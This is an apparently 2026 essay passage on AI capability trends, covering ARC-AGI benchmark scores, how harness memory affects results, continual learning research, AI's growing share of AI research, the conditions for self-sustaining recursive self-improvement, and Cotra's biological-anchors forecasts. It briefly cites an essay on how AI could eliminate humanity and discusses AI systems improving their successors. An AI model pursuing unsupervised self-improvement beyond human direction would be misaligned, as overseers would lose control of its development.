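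On unfamiliar puzzles, comparisons between models of different sizes are more informative. ARC Prize lists Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 27 billion weights, at 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026. That is higher than Opus 4.5, a leading model nine months earlier. Inkling Small scored 40.1%, compared with 36.5% for the original Inkling, released two weeks earlier. Better training evidently let developers get more from a model of a given size. Large models may have helped indirectly, though, because small ones often learn from their output.

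Some systems do without large-scale training. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million weights that repeatedly revises its own answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, with 76,000 weights, starts from random values for each puzzle and learns only from that puzzle. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* used no neural network. Its program searches for short rules that fit the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 contest winner, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

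These programs show that a system can solve some unfamiliar puzzles without much scale, though they are useless for anything like a clerk's job and so aren't alternatives to language models. They also show that different methods solve different puzzles. A rising ARC score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of scale in particular.

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. The faster rate had roughly held as of September 2026.

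The sudden change in 2024 is evidence against the view that current methods are about to stop improving, but it cannot clearly be credited to larger pretraining runs. Sarma and colleagues say that training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and such steady growth does not easily explain a sudden change. A better explanation is that the first models trained with RL to reason at length appeared in 2024.

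Better data on the effect of pretraining alone may soon be available. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A model that gives the correct token a typical probability of one in seven has a perplexity of seven. Researchers could compare these figures with the same models' performance on unfamiliar problems, before any RL, to see what better prediction contributes by itself.

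### Work without an answer key

Progress has been fastest where a program can check the result. Chollet and colleagues argue that developers can now reliably automate a task if the training data covers the relevant knowledge and the task provides a verifiable signal. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. ARC puzzles meet them too, once models have seen enough of the format, because a program can check whether a proposed rule reproduces the example pairs.

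It is less clear whether more compute helps elsewhere. On the Aggregate Digest's list, GPT-5.6 comes second of 38 models on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 59th of 158 on a test of whether models notice nonsense, where it caught only 27.3% of cases. Noticing that a question makes no sense seems easier than research mathematics, but developers have put much less effort into training models to do it. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that RL on mathematics improved performance in some other subjects and worsened it in others. Mowshowitz similarly found GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model in early December 2026, more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many ways as a practical tool, and he mostly kept using a rival.

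Harnesses can supply some of the missing checks, but somebody has to design them, and Poetiq's was specific to ARC. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet would credit a model with gains from general settings available to every user, but not from software built specifically for the benchmark.

Experiments in real workplaces are the best way to find out whether the gains extend to ordinary jobs, though their results quickly go out of date. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use AI on their own open-source projects. With the tools of early 2025, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on users' impressions, including favorable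 ones.

### Whose predictions held

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical essay from November 2025, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below one in a thousand. It claimed that generalisation improves with scale "very meagerly", if at all, and that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. The second claim was already doubtful. Six months earlier, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic check scores them, had found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with one fewer multiplication than the best previous method. Crediting the search instead of the language model would, by the same reasoning, deny most human inventors credit for their ideas.

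The best models more than doubled their ARC-AGI-2 scores within eight months of the essay, which contradicts the first claim if it means that models would not improve on unfamiliar problems. The claim may still be right if scale means only the size of the base model, which explains little of that rise. The essay also argues that real skills involve adapting as circumstances change, and that benchmarks with fixed answers don't measure this. The scores above don't refute that argument.

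Chollet's view has a mixed record. He was right that scaling up base models would not solve ARC-AGI-1, and that systems would have to adapt to each puzzle while solving it, by searching, reasoning at length or briefly retraining. In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that high accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 needed only more engineering, but that high accuracy at low cost would need new science. By December, four contest teams had passed 85% within the contest's limits. The winning code is public, so other researchers can check whether the teams used new science or succeeded without it.

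The scale hypothesis did well in its broad form, which counts RL, longer reasoning and better training as scale. Its supporters expected progress to continue and to reach harder problems, and it has. The narrower prediction, that bigger pretraining runs would be enough, failed on ARC-AGI-1.

These results matter less to people who favour continuous feedback. Models with fixed weights can now solve short unfamiliar puzzles, so not every new problem requires a change of weights. But on ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath and METR's tasks, the model starts each problem afresh, so these tests don't measure whether it would do better on its hundredth problem because of what it had learned from the first ninety-nine.

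## Can a model with fixed weights do without lasting learning?

A clerk is usually much better at her job after six months than after a week. A model with fixed weights can improve like this only if something outside the weights preserves what it learns, or if its developer keeps replacing it with a better-trained version. Developers leave lessons in the context, store them as notes, or collect them for the next round of training. The method determines what happens to the manager's correction about the customer in Lyon, who doesn't pay unless the invoice has an order number.

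### Keeping the correction in the context

Attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, lets a model act on a correction without changing its weights. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then mixes their values in proportion to how well the keys match. When the model drafts another invoice for Lyon, the keys of the correction's tokens match well, and their values make an order number more likely to appear.

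This preserves the manager's exact words, including any reasons and exceptions. But standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the context roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

If the manager makes ten corrections a day and each takes 50 tokens, a context of a million tokens can hold about eight years of them. But the work itself fills the same context in one day if the model prepares 50 invoices and uses 20,000 tokens of letters, drafts and reasoning on each. The clerk noticed that two other customers were fussy by comparing cases that nobody had corrected, and a model that keeps only the corrections would not have those cases to compare.

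When a context is full, the harness can delete the oldest messages (truncation) or have the model replace them with a summary (compaction). Truncation would eventually remove the Lyon correction, while compaction would probably keep the rule but might lose the reason for it.

### Saving a note

The model can also write the lesson down. The harness stores the note, searches its collection when a new job starts, and puts the most relevant notes in the context. A common search method turns each note and the new job into lists of numbers and picks the notes whose numbers are closest to the job's. Meta researchers introduced this combination of search and language model, called retrieval-augmented generation, in 2020. Transformer reports that mostly academics were interested at first, but that everyone uses it today.

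Each step can fail. Suppose the model writes a usable note for 90% of lessons, the harness finds the right note 90% of the time, and the model then follows it 95% of the time. If these failures are independent, a lesson has about a 77% chance of taking effect when the model needs it.

This kind of search works well for the Lyon correction, because the next invoice for that customer will mention Lyon. It works badly for the clerk's habit of checking old correspondence before she bills anyone new, because a first order from Lille may resemble none of the stored notes even though the habit applies to it. The firm could put its general lessons into every context, but somebody would have to merge them as they accumulated and delete the outdated ones. Specific notes need upkeep too. If the Lyon customer changes its accounting system in June, the old note will be wrong until someone removes it.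 The manager can at least read and correct the notes, which she can't do with weights.

### Retraining on records of use

A developer can also collect records of the model's work, select the useful ones and train a new version on them, mixing in older data so that training doesn't erase earlier abilities. The developer then tests and releases the new version. The lessons are now in the weights, so they take up no room in the context. Training can produce general habits that would be hard to put into a note.

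But retraining is the worst of the three methods for the Lyon correction. One customer's rule is a single example among millions, so the new model may not learn it, or may start asking every customer for an order number. The firm may also forbid the developer to use its correspondence.

Retraining works better for habits that many users teach at once. In a September 2025 post about its autocomplete model, Cursor reported over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took one and a half to two hours. The improved model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. A manager who makes ten corrections a day can't supply nearly that much data.

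### Games without instructions

The games of *ARC-AGI-3* test whether a system can learn something new while it works. Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for the contest. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

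A model gets a score for every level it completes:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the number taken by a typical player among those who completed the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can think for any length of time between them. If the typical player takes 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores 25%. If it takes 50, it scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops it at about that point. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that plays the first two as efficiently as people but then gets stuck scores 20% for the game.

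Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. Successful attempts typically took about eight minutes. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. According to ARC Prize, the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, but scores then rose very quickly.

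| Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for the last three models come from a news report by Faisal. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, though the figure is presumably for Anthropic's own settings. Comparing scores across the columns is misleading. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

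Some models that are good at static puzzles still learn very little in the games. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.4%. Different settings may explain part of this gap.

### What each harness keeps

Astra's weights were the same under both harnesses, so the 37-point gap between its best scores came from something other than the weights. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. With the provider's settings, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and compaction replaces the oldest messages with a summary.

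OpenAI had described the effect of the official harness on GPT-5.6 in July. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 screens would fill that space. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages nearly tripled the model's score on the public games and cut its output to about a sixth.

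ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with OpenAI's settings and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. If "none" really turns hidden reasoning off, that run had no hidden reasoning to preserve, so the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from a fuller record of the game or some other difference between the harnesses. Oddly, on the standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible replies, which that harness keeps.

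Better memory also made the runs more efficient. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, OpenAI's settings used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55. Human testers earned about $18 for each game they finished.

Astra wrote unusually dense notes, using an algebraic shorthand it had invented for the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. ARC Prize also tried a harness called PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. So notes can preserve procedures as well as facts. A model could write a program that searches a new customer's letters for complaints about earlier invoices, but it would still have to notice that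 such a program was worth writing.

A better memory doesn't help a model that never works out the rules. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its past moves with code. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the score was 0% with or without it.

Contest entries with far less computing power also did well by writing programs. According to ARC Prize, the leader in June was a small open model from Tufa Labs, which treated each game as a programming problem. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%. The runner-up finished 1.4 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The contest uses different private games, so these scores aren't directly comparable with Astra's.

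These results count against Javed's view that context only lets a model respond in ways that training has prepared. Astra worked out the rules of games it had presumably never seen. Javed could answer that training had prepared Astra for games of this general kind. ARC Prize itself worries that developers could train models on large numbers of imitation games.

The designers also made the games as different from one another as they could. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions, in which case the games were probably too similar. A lesson from one game is therefore of little use in the next, whereas the Lyon correction might help the clerk with her next customer. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can keep what it learns for the length of a game, which a person finishes in minutes, but not that it can build on its lessons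 over months.

### Methods that change weights during use

A stored note can last without any change to a model's weights, but some methods do change the weights while the model works. In test-time training, the program turns a puzzle's few examples into a small training set, for instance by hiding one example at a time and by rotating the grids or changing their colours. It trains the model briefly on this set before asking for the answer. In 2024 the technique scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The winner of the 2025 contest also used it, with a model of 4 billion weights. But such programs often discard the changes after each puzzle, so the learning doesn't last.

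Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tried to make the changes last. Their model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it, such as a list of implications. Training on this material then adjusts the model's weights, and reinforcement learning rewards it for writing material that improves its later answers. When a model with 7 billion weights was asked about a passage it could no longer see, it answered 32.7% of questions correctly before any training on the passage, 33.5% after training on the passage itself, and 47.0% after training with material it had learned to write. Training on the manager's words alone might therefore achieve very little, even if the model could repeat them perfectly. The method didn't prevent catastrophic forgetting, as performance on earlier passages declined when the model learned new ones.

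Jessy Lin, Luke Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They used a model of about 1.3 billion weights with an added memory layer, a large table of which each token uses only a few entries. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the entries it used heavily for those facts and rarely for ordinary text. They then measured how much worse it had become at an older set of general-knowledge questions.

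| Method of teaching the new facts | Fall in score on the older questions |
|---|---|
| Updating all the weights | 89% |
| Low-rank adaptation | 71% |
| Updating selected memory entries | 11% |

The selective method is a real advance because it taught the model as many new facts as the others did. But if each month's training erased 11% of what remained, only about a quarter would be left after a year. The losses might not compound like this, and a developer could reduce them by mixing in old data. Finding out would require a much longer series of updates.

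Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and adds a small network that changes as it reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2024) describe it in *Titans*. Without a term that carries over part of the previous change, the rule for updating this memory is:

M ← (1 − λ) × M − θ × ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

M is the small network that serves as the memory. It should return the value v when it receives the key k, and the gradient ∇ shows how to change M to reduce its error. The step size θ controls how quickly M learns, and λ controls how quickly it forgets. A more surprising input produces a larger error, which changes M more.

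Suppose M is a single number that starts at 0, k and v are both 1, and θ is 0.25. If nothing is forgotten, M rises to 0.5 after the first example, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. If λ is then 0.001 for each of the next 1,000 tokens and nothing refreshes M, about 37% of its value remains. In Titans, the model learns to set these rates, so it can forget less when the text seems important.

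*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several memories that change at different speeds. A fast memory could store today's correction while a slow one gradually built up general habits. Transformer compares this approach to the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes more slowly.

The largest models in the two papers had 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. They did well at predicting text and finding information in very long documents, which is useful but different from getting better at a job. Starting with small models is reasonable because experiments with them are cheap, but the methods may not work as well in a model a hundred times larger, particularly if forgetting is worse in larger models.

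### Weeks of work

Games and documents end before a learner has much chance to repeat its mistakes. *AI Won't Achieve General Intelligence Through Scaling* uses AlphaStar, a DeepMind program with fixed weights, to show what may happen over a longer period. AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II after the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself. Some leading players suspect its results then levelled off because they met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. The essay argues that such a program has the advantage over five games in one sitting but would lose it to the human over a hundred games in a month.

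The explanation is plausible but anecdotal. AlphaStar also kept no notes on its opponents between games, whereas a language model could record that a player attacks early and prepare for that next time. So the example shows the weakness of a system that has neither changing weights nor notes.

In 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month and gave it a way to keep notes. The model gave too many discounts, and an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount. The model agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. In a later phase, newer models with better records and stricter procedures ran the business more successfully. Since Anthropic changed the models, the software and the procedures, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement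 came from memory.

Similar failures occurred in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), where models managed a simulated vending machine business over more than 20 million tokens per run, with tools for saving notes. The best model earned more on average than a human tester, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context filled up, so a perfect memory might not have prevented them.

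These models date from 2025, and their successors are much better at long tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 has finished *Pokémon FireRed*. In another demonstration, it beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its training data ended. But these are selected successes, and finishing one game doesn't show whether the model would play the next game better.

### Amodei's and Douglas's forecasts

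In August 2025 Dario Amodei said Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". Neither said what result would prove him wrong, and Anthropic would benefit if people believed them.

Amodei's claim has held up fairly well for short tasks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within about six months, even though the models' weights stayed fixed during use. Part of the apparent inability to learn came from a harness that deleted what the model had worked out. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted on OpenAI's launch page, praised how efficiently Astra learns to handle new environments.

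Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. A firm that only wants the Lyon invoices to be correct may be satisfied with good notes and a model that reliably uses them. Hendrycks and colleagues would not be, because they think such workarounds hide a missing ability. To meet their standard, a released model would have to retain a correction for months, apply it to similar customers and keep its older skills, without anyone managing its notes. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, and the experiments with changing weights were too small and too short to show that a model can do it.

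## Could AI systems find what is missing themselves?

If today's systems lack something that general intelligence requires, such as a way to retain what they learn, they might still help to find it. A system that does AI research could produce a generally intelligent successor, or help people produce one, without being generally intelligent itself. If it did, the missing ingredient would have delayed general intelligence but not prevented it.

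The mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, a process now called recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this process can involve AI agents, people and automatic tests, not just one program rewriting its own code, as long as each round of improvements increases the capacity to make the next. A growing share of research work done by AI doesn't show that recursive self-improvement is happening.

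AI could shorten the search even if people still had to come up with all the ideas. Suppose researchers would need ten years to find the missing ingredient, five for thinking and five for building and testing. Agents that made the building and testing ten times faster would cut the total to five and a half years. If AI systems could also come up with the ideas, the search might not depend on people at all.

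The counterclaim is that today's systems can improve familiar kinds of methods but can't conceive the kind that would replace them. The argument that AI systems could find what is missing may also be circular. A researcher spends years learning which of her ideas tend to fail, much as the clerk learns about her customers. If good research depends on lasting learning, which today's systems lack, they would need the missing ingredient to find it. This objection is weaker for other ingredients. Poor vision, for example, would hardly stop a system from inventing a better learning algorithm.

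### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of AI's role in the company's research. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work.

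Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution. No area that Anthropic measured had reached that level. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models for the ratings, so an independent check would be useful.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any assumption of long timelines once AI systems have "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. By August, Anthropic had passed that threshold if "substantially automated" means AL3, and was about halfway there if it means AL4.

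The index measures shares of work, not the speed of progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. Anthropic has reportedly found no sustained doubling in the speed of progress. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has sketched three futures: the trend stalls, people keep directing increasingly efficient research, or AI fully improves itself. Anthropic places itself on the second path.

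OpenAI also announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that Altman had set this goal the previous October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

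According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, agents had still contributed less effort than people. The measure counts effort regardless of whether the idea being pursued is good, and agents rarely did high-level planning. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, adds that over half of the agents' successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

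Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgment is also improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. Making good decisions within a project is closer to invention than writing code is, but a good decision doesn't have to involve a new idea.

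### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research questions to answer. They took the questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when new data has made a certain kind of model less accurate, without being given the right answers.

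Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of API credit and access to graphics chips. An author of each original paper graded Claude's paper on the same question as a conference reviewer would. On a scale from 1 to 6, Claude's paper on personality traits got 2 and its paper on the alarm got 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted beforehand that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, so they had underestimated its engineering ability.

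The agents also began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' first ideas. But they tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When several designs for the alarm failed, the agent concluded that no design of that type could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers criticised draft after draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half their API credit unspent.

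This counts against the idea that such agents could find a missing ingredient unaided, since that search would probably involve many dead ends. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, acknowledge that they were publicly sceptical of runaway self-improvement beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures, but newer models have since overtaken both systems. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

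A low success rate might also matter less for AI than for people. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. If each of 30,000 independent attempts had a one in 10,000 chance of an important discovery, the chance of at least one would be about 95%, though somebody would still have to recognise it. The AI reviewers were right to reject the two papers, but both were bad, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted a good one.

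### Whether progress sustains itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Automating all the research would not guarantee it, because discoveries may get harder to make faster than the systems get better at making them. Their condition, in simplified notation, is:

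r × e × c > 1

Here r, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are twice as efficient if they reach the same capability with half the training compute. The term e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and c converts efficiency into points on that index. Cunningham and colleagues put c at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

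They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. The loop then sustains itself if e is above about 0.15. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The actual productivity gain has probably been less than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. On these figures, AI speeds up its own development, but progress would gradually slow if the other inputs stopped growing.

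The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% a point. But an average over 16 points may hide a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

The threshold is uncertain as well. They cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If we use that estimate and change nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. So the calculation gives some reason to think the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but a plausible change in one input reverses the result.

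Even a self-sustaining loop might soon stall. If training a model involves two processes that each cost $1 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total falls from $2 million to $1.01 million. After that, making the same process even cheaper saves almost nothing. If general intelligence requires a new way of learning, agents that only make the current one cheaper could reach a similar limit.

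### Inventing a replacement

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check. It is easy to measure whether a change makes a model run faster, but a new architecture's advantage may appear only in a large training run. Suppose agents propose 10,000 architectures. If testing each one for $1,000 is enough to identify the ten best, and those ten then need $1 million trials each, the search costs $20 million. If the small tests can't identify the best ones, trying all 10,000 at full size costs $10 billion. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so small tests would have understated that advantage.

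Lasting learning is also slow to test, because finding out whether a system improves over six months in a job takes six months. Simulated jobs could be quicker, but researchers would have to show that success in them carries over to real jobs.

Automated search has already found at least one small component that works in large models. In 2017 Google researchers used it to look for a replacement for the ReLU, and it found a function they named Swish:

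Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

Meta's Llama models and many other language models now use Swish, a function found by automated search. But people had chosen which part to replace and which mathematical operations the search could combine, and other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand. Swish shows that automated search can find something that works in large models, though it is a much smaller advance than a new architecture.

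ASI-Arch, one of the experiments that Kirgis and colleagues list, comes closer. It proposes, builds and analyses versions of linear attention, a cheaper form of the attention that transformers use, and keeps those that perform best by fixed criteria. But people had already invented linear attention, and a design that does well by those criteria may not work in a frontier model. In another experiment on the list, agents beat a human record for training a small language model quickly. These results, like the figures on code and agent-workdays, are mainly evidence that AI can speed up research of a known kind.

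Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system pursuing better benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its weights during use. Such an algorithm would supply much of what Sutton and Javed think is missing.

Researchers could test whether AI can invent new methods by training a model only on text from before June 2017, when the transformer paper appeared, and asking it to improve machine translation. If thousands of attempts produced only better LSTMs, the claim that AI can only refine the methods it is given would look stronger. If the model arrived at something like the transformer, that claim would be hard to maintain, though the step would be smaller than it sounds because researchers had been adding attention to LSTMs since 2014.

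## How forecasts handle the uncertainty

Nobody knows whether today's systems lack an essential ingredient, or how long people and AI systems would need to find one. Anyone who gives a date for AGI has to guess at both and decide what would count as AGI. Forecasters do this differently, so two of them can expect much the same progress and still publish dates decades apart.

### Biological anchors

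In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated when it would become possible to train "transformative AI", a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, biological anchors, uses the human brain as evidence of how much computation is enough. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she estimated how much computation training such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020, then projected when a developer could afford it as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

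The compute requirement is the harder part because there are several ways to count the computation that went into a human brain. Cotra weighed six hypotheses. One counts the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. Another counts the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors after the first neurons evolved. A third, the genome anchor, assumes a model that computes as fast as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

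The other three assume an ordinary neural network that computes as fast as a brain. They differ in effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This takes no more than about a second for a model that predicts text, but might take months for one learning to manage customers. Cotra's short horizons run up to about 17 minutes, her medium ones up to 12 days and her long ones up to 32 years.

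The last two columns of the table are a rough calculation, not Cotra's own result. The calculation starts from the roughly 10^23 operations used to train GPT-3 and assumes that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grows by a factor of 3.6 or 10.7 every year from 2020.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median compute (FLOP) | Year at 3.6 times a year | Year at 10.7 times a year |
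|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Network, short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Network, long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |
| None of these | 10% | Unknown | – | – |

Cotra expected growth in budgets and improvements in chip prices to slow, so her dates were later than a constant 3.6 would give. She put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and rounded her median to 2050.

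This scheme can represent an ability that today's models lack only as a need for more compute. For example, Cotra thought a model might need training over long episodes before it could pick up new skills quickly, so she raised her estimate of the horizon length. This is reasonable for an ability that enough training could produce. Only the last 10% allows for abilities that no amount of training with existing methods would produce.

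A review under Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, argues that the framework assumes very little, because someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the compute requirement. This is true, but the forecast date then depends mainly on a number the user has guessed.

### Critics and corrections

Some of Cotra's defenders claim less for the method. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* refers sceptical readers to a follow-up post arguing that the anchors are for "bounding, not pinpointing" a date. Evolution is the natural upper bound, since it produced general intelligence. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the anchor assumes training environments that need little computation. Copying evolution would require a simulated world, which could take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game.

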